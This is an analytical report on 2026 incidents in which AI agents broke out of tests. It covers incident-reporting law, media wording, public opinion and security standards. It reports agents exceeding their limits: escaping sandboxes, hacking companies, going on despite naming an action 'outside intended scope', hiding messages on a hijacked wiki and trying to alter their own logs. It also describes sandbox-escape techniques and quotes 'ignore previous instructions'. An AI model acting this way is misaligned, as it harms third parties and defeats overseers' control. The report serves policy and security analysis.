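Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it was probably not reportable, because OpenAI was running an internal test with an unreleased model. Under Article 2(8), the Act "does not apply to any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it reaches the market, and Küsters reads Article 55 as applying only to providers of models already on the market.

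But a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was also involved. DIGITAL SME, an association of small technology firms, points out that this model has been released and is available in Europe. If it was already on the market when OpenAI ran the test, Article 2(8) would not exclude its testing. OpenAI has said the unreleased model was mainly responsible, but the definition of a serious incident includes indirect causes.

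The Commission also reads the duty broadly. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) quotes its view that the obligation to assess and mitigate risks applies "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. The European Commission's *Recital 115* supports this reading, because it refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". However, a recital explains a law and can't override its articles. Experts also have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers over an unreleased model, according to Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels whom Soares also quotes. He describes the Act as product legislation, which regulates what companies put on the market.

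Article 2(8) does not exclude "testing in real world conditions". The Act also defines a "real-world testing plan", which suggests that the phrase means trials that somebody intended to run outside the laboratory. The agents certainly reached the real world, but that alone may not count as such testing.

Even if everyone agreed that the Act covers tests, one could still object that the harm wasn't serious enough. Fischer and Presta doubt that the break-in led to any of the outcomes in the definition. They link to the Lawfare article in support, although its subheading says that the incident was reportable. Credentials, code and other data were stolen from Hugging Face, which could be "serious harm to property" only if data counts as property. Under the Commission's draft guidance, as Taylor Wessing summarises it, it matters how significant the damaged property is and whether the damage is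 permanent. The guidance was written for high-risk systems, not for Article 55, but it is the best available indication of how the Commission understands the phrase. A company can replace stolen credentials, and it still has its code after someone copies it. If the stolen data had included personal information, the part of the definition about fundamental rights would offer a better argument for reporting.

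The argument for reporting is therefore much stronger under the Code than under the Act alone. OpenAI had signed the Code, which gives five days for reporting serious cyberattacks, and the Commission had said that cybersecurity breaches count. Relying on the narrower definition would have been risky for OpenAI, and it did report the incident. A break-in involving only an unreleased model would be a harder case, because both objections would apply in full. One of Anthropic's July incidents comes close, since the only model involved was an internal research model.

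The table applies each law to the break-in. The dates count from 19 July, when OpenAI received the alert that led it to discover the activity.

| Law | Applied in July 2026? | Nearest trigger | Did the break-in meet it? | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, but the AI Office could not yet enforce it | Serious harm to property, or breach of fundamental-rights duties | Doubtful on the published facts | "Without undue delay" |
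| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories | Serious cybersecurity breach | Probably | 24 July |
| AI Act, Article 73 | No | Serious incident involving a high-risk system | No, because this was a test of general-purpose models | None |
| California, SB 53 | Yes | Deception that subverts the developer's controls | Probably not, because of the catastrophic-risk requirement | 3 August, if it applied |
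| New York, RAISE Act | No, starts in 2027 | Same as California | Probably not | 22 July, if it had applied |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No, starts in 2027 | Same as California | Probably not | 22 July, if it had applied |
| China, generative AI rules | Yes | Illegal content from a public service in China | No | None |

Foo reported for Reuters on 31 July that the Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the hacking incidents (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). The talks don't show when OpenAI sent its first report on the break-in, so it is unclear whether the company met the Code's deadline.

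### RubyGems and the German wiki

In September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, that May. They said the agents had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the attempted exploitation. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report.

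The headline of Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* says that OpenAI had failed to report the incident in accordance with EU rules, but the article acknowledges that the law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report. Soares later wrote that Brussels had "admitted" that OpenAI failed to submit a required report. It is well established that OpenAI didn't submit a report, but not that it was required to. If OpenAI's account is correct, nothing serious happened. If the researchers are correct, there was an attempted attack, but an attempt that did no serious damage counts as a near miss under the Code, and OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if the attack had succeeded.

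Outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported another incident, in which its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there, using it to pass messages to one another. On 7 September, TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reported that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson whom Reuters had quoted, had confirmed the filing. Eleven days later, Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported the incident. TNW's version is better supported because it names the official and quotes what he said about such reports, but the Commission has not published the document.

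Hennis argues that OpenAI may not have been required to report the wiki incident either, since nobody died and no infrastructure failed. He suggests that the company had a reason to report it anyway, because it had just promised to disclose more. The Code makes reporting easier by stating that it "is not an admission of wrongdoing". If both Hennis and TNW are right, OpenAI reported a strange but apparently harmless event and did not report an alleged attack on a software registry. The number of reports the AI Office receives would then be a poor guide to the number of serious incidents.

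### The Medicare statistics portal

OpenAI also discovered that one of its agents had breached a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, the company waited a month before telling the Australian government, and then did so by emailing a general public inbox. It later apologised and admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before finishing its internal investigation.

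Stricter definitions in California or Europe would not have fixed this. Each of these laws requires companies to report to its own jurisdiction's authorities, and none of the incident triggers described above requires them to tell a foreign victim. If the breach was a serious cyberattack, the Code would have required OpenAI to inform the AI Office in Brussels within five days, while the agency in Canberra could still have been waiting. The Code does address the excuse OpenAI gave, because it allows a company to send an incomplete first report and requires it to record what it doesn't yet know.

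### What the EU AI Office has done

The AI Office has asked companies for information, but as of late November 2026, none of the reports on its work describes a fine, a restriction on a model, or a formal finding that a company broke the reporting rules.

The Commission's first formal step was to write to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia, as *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on 26 August. Soares says the questions concerned security, access for independent testers, and monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), and it did not write to some developers with which it had already been in close contact. The letters were therefore not an inquiry into any single incident.

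In October, the office turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, and successive accounts made this step sound more formal. Stegmüller, in *Hugging-Face-Hack*, reported that the office was demanding detailed information about security incidents in the companies' cybersecurity tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said that the EU "is investigating" the companies. Fischer and Presta, citing Euronews, then wrote that the office had judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and "opened an investigation".

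The most recent account, Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, supports the more modest wording. It summarises a November report that the Commission had asked both companies for additional information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter urging the Commission to follow up with evaluations, removal from the market and fines, which suggests that the Commission had not yet done so.

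"Formal request for information" is more exact than "investigation", which may make readers imagine a formal case with charges. "Investigation" is still fair in its everyday sense, since an authority that asks a company detailed questions about an incident is investigating it. The more exact term doesn't make the step sound trivial, because TNW notes that the Commission can fine a company for supplying incomplete information. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

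### Unclear wording and deliberate limits

Better definitions would close only some of these gaps. One test is whether a company would have to report an incident if everyone agreed on the facts and on the meaning of every word.

Agreement on what the law covers would help determine whether the Hugging Face break-in had to be reported. Legislators could specify whether "serious harm to property" includes stolen data, whether Article 55 covers tests of unreleased models, and what counts as a deceptive technique. Küsters suggests that the Commission could settle the question about tests through the Code or guidance on Article 55, which would be faster than amending the Act.

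A shared definition of "exfiltration" would not make California's law cover the agent that copied its weights to a rented server, because legislators chose to require death or bodily injury. The EU also set deliberate limits. If an agent shut down a power grid for a day and engineers then fully restored it, the disruption would be serious but not irreversible, so it would count as a serious incident only if it also caused one of the other outcomes, such as a death.

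There are good reasons for a high threshold. Axios reported tens of thousands of problematic events at AI companies. A low threshold might produce reports on that scale, and a small state office could easily miss the few that mattered. Companies also need to know in advance what they must report, especially when a mistake can lead to a fine, and an injury is usually easier to establish than a model's deception. Arnold and Llerena want broader reporting, but they accept that urgent reports can distract a company while it is still containing an incident, and they warn that a badly designed duty can discourage companies from looking for problems. Anthropic found its break-ins by searching old test runs, and a company that expected every discovery to bring a legal dispute might search less thoroughly.

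Politics also mattered in California. The governor had vetoed an earlier AI safety bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, and KQED reports that the governor signed SB 53 only after legislators softened it to overcome industry opposition. A broader reporting trigger might have kept the bill from becoming law. Wiener still considers the law strong and says his work isn't finished.

Arnold and Llerena object to high thresholds mainly because governments would hear about a disaster that killed 50 people even without a reporting duty. Such a duty is most useful for events that outsiders would not otherwise discover, and most of those do little visible harm. They also object that a company may have to know whether its model was deceptive before it knows whether to report, although finding out is one of the purposes of a report. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when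 they cause no harm, and would add events that are unexpected or that reveal a failure of safeguards.

The objection is persuasive for laws that require only a date and a short summary, because such a report takes a company very little work. It is weaker for the EU's Code, which calls for an analysis of causes and regular updates. Arnold and Llerena propose keeping rapid reports for the most severe events and letting companies describe the rest periodically, in aggregated and anonymised form if necessary. This would address most of the worry about volume but would not end arguments over wording, since "unexpected" is at least as vague as "deceptive", and two companies could classify the same escape differently. Arnold and Llerena would therefore let regulators refine the categories by rule, so that regulators could correct a bad definition without waiting for a new law.

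## Does the choice of words change how the public sees the risk?

The choice of words probably matters when it changes what readers believe happened, but the evidence is indirect. Nobody appears to have tested "escape" or "rogue" by showing people different accounts of the same AI incident. The closest experiments compare human-like and mechanical descriptions of AI, and they mostly find small effects or none. Surveys from 2026 show widespread worry about AI, but they can't show how much of it came from word choice.

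### Experiments on wording

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports on a final sample of 815 American adults who read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Half of the main groups read a version with human-like language, such as a remark that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do". The others read a version that referred instead to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions on subjects such as who is responsible when AI does harm and whether humans could lose control of it.

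The researchers used Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. On 12 of the 13 measures, the data favoured the hypothesis that human-like wording made no difference, and the other result was inconclusive. A separate group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. They came to see AI's effect on society more negatively (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and lost some confidence in safety testing (about 37). These factors measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change.

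Hou and colleagues concluded that readers may respond more to the substance of a text than to its style. Their study is good evidence against the idea that a few human-like verbs quickly change people's opinions. It is weaker evidence about "rogue", because the results for loss of control and for the AI's own responsibility were inconclusive when the researchers looked only at texts about language models. The study could also have missed small effects. By a standard calculation, a comparison between groups of about 360 people can reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's answers vary).

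A bigger difficulty is that the researchers kept the facts the same when they edited the texts. Replacing "used an open connection" with "escaped" changes a fact, because "escaped" implies that there was a barrier. The result may not apply to the words people dispute most in incident reports.

Two other experiments measured trust, not perceived danger. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious products. Overall, participants were no more likely to trust products described in human-like terms, although the effect of the wording depended somewhat on the product.

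Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, gave 862 Germans a news-style article that described a medical chatbot in machine-like terms, human-like terms or neither. When the article emphasised risks, machine-like terms raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, compared with the article that used neither. Human-like terms raised it by 0.28, which was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. When the article emphasised progress, the advantage of machine-like terms disappeared.

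This partly supports the worry that technical language can be reassuring. But the machine-like version also stressed the chatbot's precision and objectivity, so participants may have been responding to that praise. In a second experiment, 868 people read an article and then talked to a chatbot. Emphasising risk had no reliable direct effect on their trust, and the indirect effect, through fear, was only about 0.05 points.

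### Experiments on the message

Larger changes to a text have clearer effects. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments with 10,800 participants that compared headlines about catastrophe, immediate harm and the benefits of AI. The catastrophe headlines increased concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about immediate harm, which remained much greater. If incident headlines work the same way, an alarming story about an "escape" would not necessarily distract readers from more ordinary problems.

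People can be concerned about a risk without being willing to act on it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people. Existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising them, and risks to jobs and children had the most potential.

A real incident may make catastrophe seem more plausible. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups whose members recorded their reactions to a script as they listened. The July script included warnings from the heads of AI companies, which did not persuade conservatives. The August script replaced these with the story of an OpenAI model "escaping its 'sandbox'" and hacking others. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that most participants had not heard of the incident and many were horrified.

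Engagious did not randomly assign people to the two scripts, and the scripts differed in other ways. In the August script, Engagious dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, added one that it is dehumanising, and acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. No group heard the same story without the word "escaping". Engagious was also looking for a persuasive case for regulation, and participants in July had supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. The tests suggest that a concrete event persuades people better than a warning from an executive, but they provide little evidence about the effect of the wording.

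### Surveys before and after the summer

Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 50% a year earlier. Pew surveyed 3,488 people between 22 and 28 June, before anyone had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. It published the figure on 18 August, and TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* followed a day later, so readers could easily have mistaken the concern for a reaction to the summer's break-ins. The largest rise in Pew's figures, from 38% to 52%, came between 2022 and 2023.

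Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a better comparison because Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September. In September, 53% of Americans thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. This is evidence against a large shift in general opinion over the summer. It doesn't rule out a change in how people see autonomous agents, since someone could fear them without expecting to be affected personally. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous agents.

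Other polls show a small rise in concern about AI, but it could be due to chance. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 percentage points. If the August poll was about the same size, the margin for the difference between them is about 4 points, which is larger than the rise. Both polls came after OpenAI's disclosure, and an Anthropic researcher resigned over the danger to humanity between the two. 69% of respondents said they had followed news of major AI companies calling for slower development and stronger oversight.

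The trend also differs by political group. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals with this worry rose from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups lived through the same incidents but may have read different accounts of them. Party politics could also explain the gap, especially with elections approaching and the president opposing a slowdown.

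A poll conducted only once can't show a change in opinion. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported in October that 64% held that view and that about 80% considered it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Those answers show that the public takes the risk seriously, but people could have given them without ever seeing the word "rogue".

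Better-timed surveys would help show when any change in opinion happened. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July, including 1,241 from its previous round. Interviewing the same people again would show whether they had changed their minds since just before OpenAI's disclosure. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) draws on a survey that ran from 5 July to 1 August, so researchers could compare people who answered before and after the disclosure. Neither comparison could separate the effect of the break-in from the effect of the words journalists used for it, because the public learned of both at once.

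### An experiment that could separate words from events

Researchers could randomly assign people to read different accounts of two incidents, one in which an agent got past a barrier and one in which someone had left a connection open. These headlines could serve as the test versions:

| Wording | Agent got past a barrier | Someone left a connection open |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatic | "AI escaped its test and hacked a company" (accurate) | The same headline (wrong about the barrier) |
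| Mild | "Test misconfiguration exposed a company's data" (wrong about the cause) | The same headline (leaves out what the AI did) |
| Plain | "AI exploited a flaw to leave its test, then hacked a company" | "AI used a connection left open by mistake, then hacked a company" |

The article under each headline would give the same facts about the harm. Another group would read an unrelated article, which would show how much the incident itself affected people's opinions.

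The researchers should ask readers factual questions about the incident as well as measuring how worried they are. A headline that makes people more worried isn't necessarily misleading, because the incident may warrant the worry. But if readers of the dramatic version wrongly believe that Anthropic's models broke through a barrier, the wording has misinformed them. The same goes for readers of the mild version who don't realise that an AI attacked anyone.

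Detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,600 people per group, or roughly 11,000 in total, about as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. Asking the same people again a few weeks later would show whether any effect lasted. Hou and colleagues point out that small effects could add up when people see the same language repeatedly, and a single reading session can't test that.

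Counting words in headlines cannot replace this experiment. Hou and colleagues cite several analyses showing that writing about AI often describes it in human terms, and Miner's comparison of escape headlines shows that journalists used one word for very different events, but neither measures what readers believed. Even if "rogue" became more common as worry increased, editors might have chosen the word because their readers were already worried.

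### Opposite errors

Dramatic wording can make a configuration fault look like a plan. The Register wrote that "Claude models escaped sandboxes to access the open internet and attack three organizations". The "to" implies that the models got out in order to find victims, but they were already online. Cyber Security News wrote that Anthropic "confirms" its model had hacked organisations "by breaking test environment", although Anthropic had explicitly denied an escape.

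Numbers can also make an incident sound more dramatic. Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, an essay about the Hugging Face break-in, objects that "1,200 agents" suggests 1,200 different systems, when it was mostly one model running many times. The correction is useful, but the number still matters because the copies exchanged messages and each could act separately.

Mild wording can make a serious act look routine. *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?* (O'Brien, 2026), published on 25 September, carries the summary line "Recent AI breakouts reveal evaluation flaws, not rogue models". The evaluations did have flaws, but Anthropic had concluded two weeks earlier that its models' behaviour was also at fault. Someone who read only that line might think a better test environment would have solved the whole problem.

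The essay on Cybernetic Forests makes a similar mistake when it says that OpenAI "left a door open". The phrase fits Anthropic's tests, but OpenAI's models had to exploit a flaw to get out, as the essay itself explains. The essay also quotes a message in which an agent acknowledged that attacking outside infrastructure was "outside intended scope". The agent then proposed to continue because the task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Describing this as an open door leaves out the models' own actions, which concern safety researchers most.

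### Publicity, warning shot or ordinary mistake?

Some critics think dramatic language serves the companies. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, calls it "convenient" for them and borrows the phrase "accountability laundering" from the researcher Kate Crawford, who described how designers, deployers and users can all pass on the blame. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* calls the break-in "a major security failure that the company has turned into a PR opportunity". A story about a model that nobody could contain also makes the model seem very capable, which could impress investors and customers.

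This argument has some merit, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic first described its own incident as an escape. Dramatic headlines also did not protect OpenAI from a lawsuit in California. Hou and colleagues found that human-like wording probably did not change how much responsibility readers assigned to developers, although their texts were general explainers, not accounts of a break-in. The public does not seem to have been won over either, since 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in AI company leaders.

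Other people, eventually including OpenAI, call the same events warning shots, meaning incidents that do limited damage but reveal a much larger danger. The argument for the phrase is based on what the agents did, such as coordinating with one another and trying to alter their own logs, not on how many people were hurt. The UK AI Security Institute, as quoted by Ahmed, wrote that it had never seen risks of autonomy and deception "manifest this clearly, without specific prompting, in the real-world". The weakness of "warning shot" is that it includes a prediction about what later models will do, so a reader can accept every fact about the break-in and still disagree that it was a warning.

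Many security writers and engineers emphasise ordinary mistakes. Cybernetic Forests lists decisions by people at OpenAI, who turned off safeguards, set tasks no model had ever solved, and did not monitor the runs. Ahmed quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who said Anthropic's agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". The word "exactly" obscures the fact that the instructions described fictional companies and the models attacked real ones.

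These views can both be true, since poor security can be the reason an agent got out and the agent's behaviour afterwards can still be a warning. The German journalist Kerstin Stief, quoted in Bukro's *Misbehaving AI*, holds both. She calls the Mythos Preview escape an early warning sign of an industry whose capabilities are growing faster than its controls, "not of machines acting with intent".

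The real disagreement is whether fixing the test environments would be enough. The evidence favours those who also blame the models, because in Anthropic's replays, models given the same open connection behaved very differently from one another. The security writers are still right that the environments should be fixed first, because an agent without internet access could not have attacked those companies.

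### "Genie behavior"

Security expert Bruce Schneier has proposed the term "genie behavior" for when an AI does what someone asked in a way they didn't expect or want. The term lets people describe an incident without choosing between a rogue model and a human mistake. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) excludes from the definition prompt injection and plain failure, such as supplying figures for the wrong quarter. In genie behavior, the user and the AI are both working to complete the task. The idea is close to specification gaming, but the term is easier for a general reader to understand.

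Schneier applied the new term to the UK institute's tests in his Schneier on Security post *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*. After reading the published prompt, he concluded that the models "didn't break any rules" and had instead found loopholes. This distinction is helpful because nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. But he still used "Going Rogue" in the headline, which implies that they did break rules. The new term did not settle the argument among his readers. One commented that "runaway AI" was a way for large companies to avoid accountability, while another thought the incident showed that defenders could not rely on human vigilance alone.

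The term fits some incidents better than others. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, apply it to the break-in by OpenAI's agents, to an agent that deleted a company's database and backups, and to one that got somebody into a full gym class by working out how to cancel other people's bookings. They write that the AI completed its task in all three cases. That is doubtful for OpenAI's agents, whose efforts did not improve their test scores. "Loophole" is also a poor description of attacking infrastructure that one of the agents had identified in a message as out of scope.

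"Genie behavior" is more neutral than "rogue" because it draws attention to the instructions as well as the model. It is not completely neutral, since a genie has a mind of its own and is malicious in many stories. The term also covers both a cancelled gym booking and a break-in at another company, so a reporter who uses it still has to explain what the agent did and who was harmed. Nobody seems to have tested how readers understand it.

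### Guidance for journalists

Little guidance for journalists on these terms has been published. The closest is Bukro's article for the Ethics AdviceLine for Journalists, which compares two headlines about the Hugging Face break-in. One refers to a "Fully Autonomous AI Cyberattack" that exploits "0-day Flaws", and he guesses that fewer than 1% of Americans could understand it. In the other, an AI broke out of its sandbox and hacked a company, and nobody had told it to do either. He finds this one easier to understand, although "sandbox" might make some readers think it was a joke.

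Bukro's advice is mainly to explain jargon, and he provides a glossary with entries for "sandbox", "zero-day vulnerability" and "autonomous AI agent", among others. The glossary would help a reporter who doesn't know the technical terms, but it has no entries for "escape", "breakout" or "rogue", which are harder to use correctly because they look like ordinary English. Bukro himself refers to "the Claude and OpenAI sandbox escapes". He also conflates the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July with the April test in which a simulated user had told Mythos Preview to get out. A journalist who relied on his account could easily report that Anthropic had asked its models to escape and that they had then attacked three organisations.

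## What do cybersecurity standards offer, and where do they fall short?

Security engineers had trouble with inconsistent names long before AI agents existed. In the 1990s, two scanning tools could report the same software flaw under different names, and a customer who ran both might think there were two flaws. In 1999 MITRE started CVE, a public list that gives each known flaw one number. CVE and the standards that supplement it work well for flaws in software, including the software around AI models. Investigators can usually use them to describe what an agent did to somebody's computers, but they are much less help in explaining why it did so.

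### One flaw in six standards

In 2026 the security company Pillar Security published a flaw in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent. Each of the main standards has a different part in describing such a flaw:

| Standard | Its job | For the Cursor flaw |
|---|---|---|
| CVE | Numbers a particular flaw | CVE-2026-48124 |
| CWE | Names a type of weakness | CWE-94 and CWE-829 |
| CVSS | Scores severity from 0 to 10 | 8.5 ("high") |
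| ATT&CK | Names attackers' behaviour | "Escape to Host" is probably the closest entry |
| VERIS | Describes an incident: who did what, to which asset, with what effect | Nothing to record unless someone used the flaw in an attack |
| STIX | Carries the data in a format that other software can read | Could link the flaw's number to an attacker's technique |

The code editor Cursor has an agent that can change files and run commands on a programmer's computer, and by default its commands run in a sandbox. *CVE-2026-48124 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), explains that versions before 3.0.0 could run "hooks" without asking the user. A hook is a command in a project's settings that the editor runs automatically, in this case when the agent finishes its turn. The agent could write a hook while inside the sandbox, and the editor would then run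 it outside.

GitHub, one of the organisations authorised to assign CVE numbers, reserved this number on 20 May 2026 and published the record on 15 June. It used "sandbox escape" in the title (GCVE, *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration*, 2026), but the description mentions sandbox escape only as one of several possible results.

The CWE labels are more exact than the title. CWE-94 is code injection, and CWE-829 means that a program includes functions from a source it should not trust. Both describe a flaw in the editor, which trusted a file that the agent could write. But neither label is specific to sandboxes or AI agents, so a search for either one would also return many flaws unrelated to agents.

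Searching for "sandbox escape" has the opposite problem, because Cursor has had other flaws with the same label but different causes. Lutra Security's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026) describes one that let the agent widen the sandbox to include folders outside the project. Lutra Security's *Cursor* (2026) describes another that let the agent start a container with enough privileges to reach the user's files. Version 3.0 fixed all three flaws, but each needed a different repair.

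Severity scores are also hard to compare, because the same flaw can score differently under different versions of CVSS. The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026) gives the folder flaw a score of 9.8, or 9.3 under the newer CVSS 4.0. The hook flaw's 8.5 is a CVSS 4.0 score, so it should be compared with the 9.3. The 8.5 is GitHub's assessment alone. NVD had not added its own score, and OpenCVE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via Claude hook configuration* (2026) lists NVD's status as "Deferred".

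CVSS 4.0 rates the impact on the vulnerable system separately from the impact on other systems. GitHub rated the hook flaw's impact on the vulnerable system as high and its impact on other systems as none. If the sandbox were the vulnerable system, an escape would affect another system, so GitHub presumably treated the editor and the user's computer as one system. That is reasonable, but it means readers can't tell from the score that the flaw allowed a sandbox escape.

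### An escape from an unbroken sandbox

*The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026), published for Pillar Security, reports the hook flaw and six other findings across four coding tools. Despite the title, the researchers found that the agents seldom had to break a sandbox directly. Usually an agent wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran or loaded that file. The Next Web's article *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* has a section headed "The escape that isn't one". Miner calls this kind of event a "host-trust handoff" and describes the agent as staying inside the sandbox.

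Whether it was an escape depends on whether the sandbox was meant to confine only the agent's own commands, which it did, or to stop the agent from causing any command to run on the user's computer, which it did not. Cohen and colleagues take the broader view of its purpose, arguing that an agent that can write other programs' future inputs "was never sandboxed in the first place".

The broader view makes more sense for users, who care about what happens to their computers. Engineers learn more from the term "host-trust handoff", because the editor had to stop trusting files that the agent could write, and a stronger sandbox would not have helped.

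The seven findings also had different official records. When Pillar published them on 20 July, only the hook flaw had a CVE number, so a count of CVE numbers would have missed the other six. Vendors had patched two of those, which were still waiting for numbers, and had fixed another two and published advisories for them. Google lowered the severity of the last two, both in its Antigravity tool, because it considered them difficult to exploit. Pillar listed neither a CVE number nor an advisory for those two.

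### Catalogues of attacks on AI

ATT&CK, which MITRE also maintains, sorts attackers' behaviour into tactics and techniques. A tactic is an aim, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is a way to achieve it. MITRE's ATLAS is a similar catalogue for attacks on AI systems. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports that ATLAS grew from 66 techniques in October 2025 to 84 in November. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly and lets users filter techniques by maturity.

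The maturity labels in MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) separate techniques that attackers have used from those that researchers have only demonstrated or consider feasible. In the July 2026 release, prompt injection is "Realized" and "Escape to Host" is "Demonstrated". A journalist could use these labels to check whether a technique was new, but they apply to techniques, not individual events.

ATLAS would probably cover the Cursor flaw under "Escape to Host". Although the entry begins with breaking out of a container or virtual machine, which did not happen here, one of its examples is someone changing an agent's configuration so that its tools run on the host computer instead of in the sandbox. That is close to what a hook could do.

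Even MITRE's two catalogues can differ in their categories. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) reports that in April 2026 MITRE split ATT&CK's "Defense Evasion" tactic for business networks into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment". The July release of ATLAS still has "Defense Evasion". An analyst who compares counts from the two catalogues, or from ATT&CK before and after April, has to convert the categories first.

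MITRE also runs a scheme for organisations to share anonymised reports of AI incidents. MITRE says the scheme covers "attacks or accidents", which is broader than ATLAS. In the July release of ATLAS, all 16 tactic descriptions begin "The adversary is". Unless a company treated its own agent as the adversary, it could therefore report an accident to the scheme and find no tactic that fits.

In February 2026 MITRE (2026) investigated incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that acts across its users' systems without continuous human oversight. It matched the security threats to ATLAS techniques and identified protective measures. This approach suits cases in which someone has manipulated the agent, but it is less useful when the agent has misread its user's request.

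ATLAS also uses "loss of control" differently from most writing about AI safety, in which the developer loses control. Its entry for "Deploy AI Agent" covers attackers who launch an agent inside a victim's network. The entry describes this as "a loss of control for the adversary" because the agent makes some of its own decisions.

### Three definitions of jailbreak and prompt injection

Two other organisations publish widely used vocabularies. NIST's report AI 100-2 classifies attacks on AI mainly by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. OWASP, the security non-profit whose list of agent risks the Agent Incident Registry uses, has a separate list of ten risks for applications built on language models. ATLAS, the 2025 edition of NIST's report and OWASP's 2025 list define "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently:

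| Source | Jailbreak | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| MITRE ATLAS | Getting a model "to ignore, circumvent, or override" its safety behaviour or guardrails | Malicious prompts that cause a model to "act in unintended ways" |
| NIST AI 100-2 | A "direct prompting attack" meant to get round restrictions on a model's output | An attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a "higher-trust party" |
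| OWASP | "A form of prompt injection" that makes a model disregard its safety protocols | User prompts that alter a model's behaviour or output "in unintended ways" |

If the owner of a downloadable model edits its weights so that it no longer refuses anything, that is a jailbreak under ATLAS's definition but not under NIST's or OWASP's, which require a prompt.

If someone uses role-play to talk a model into writing a forbidden text, and no application has given the model instructions, OWASP, NIST and ATLAS would all call this a jailbreak. OWASP would also call it a prompt injection, because it treats jailbreaks as a type of injection. NIST would not, because the user's text has no prompt from a more trusted party to interfere with. ATLAS probably would, since its "direct" form of injection includes a user getting the model to produce harmful content.

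ATLAS's two definitions are also hard to tell apart. Its list of jailbreak strategies includes telling the model to "ignore previous instructions", while its entry on injection describes prompts that make a model "ignore aspects of its original instructions". NIST's definitions are the easiest to apply consistently, because they rely on much the same test as Willison's rule about trusted and untrusted text. But anyone comparing counts of prompt injections should find out which definition was used for each.

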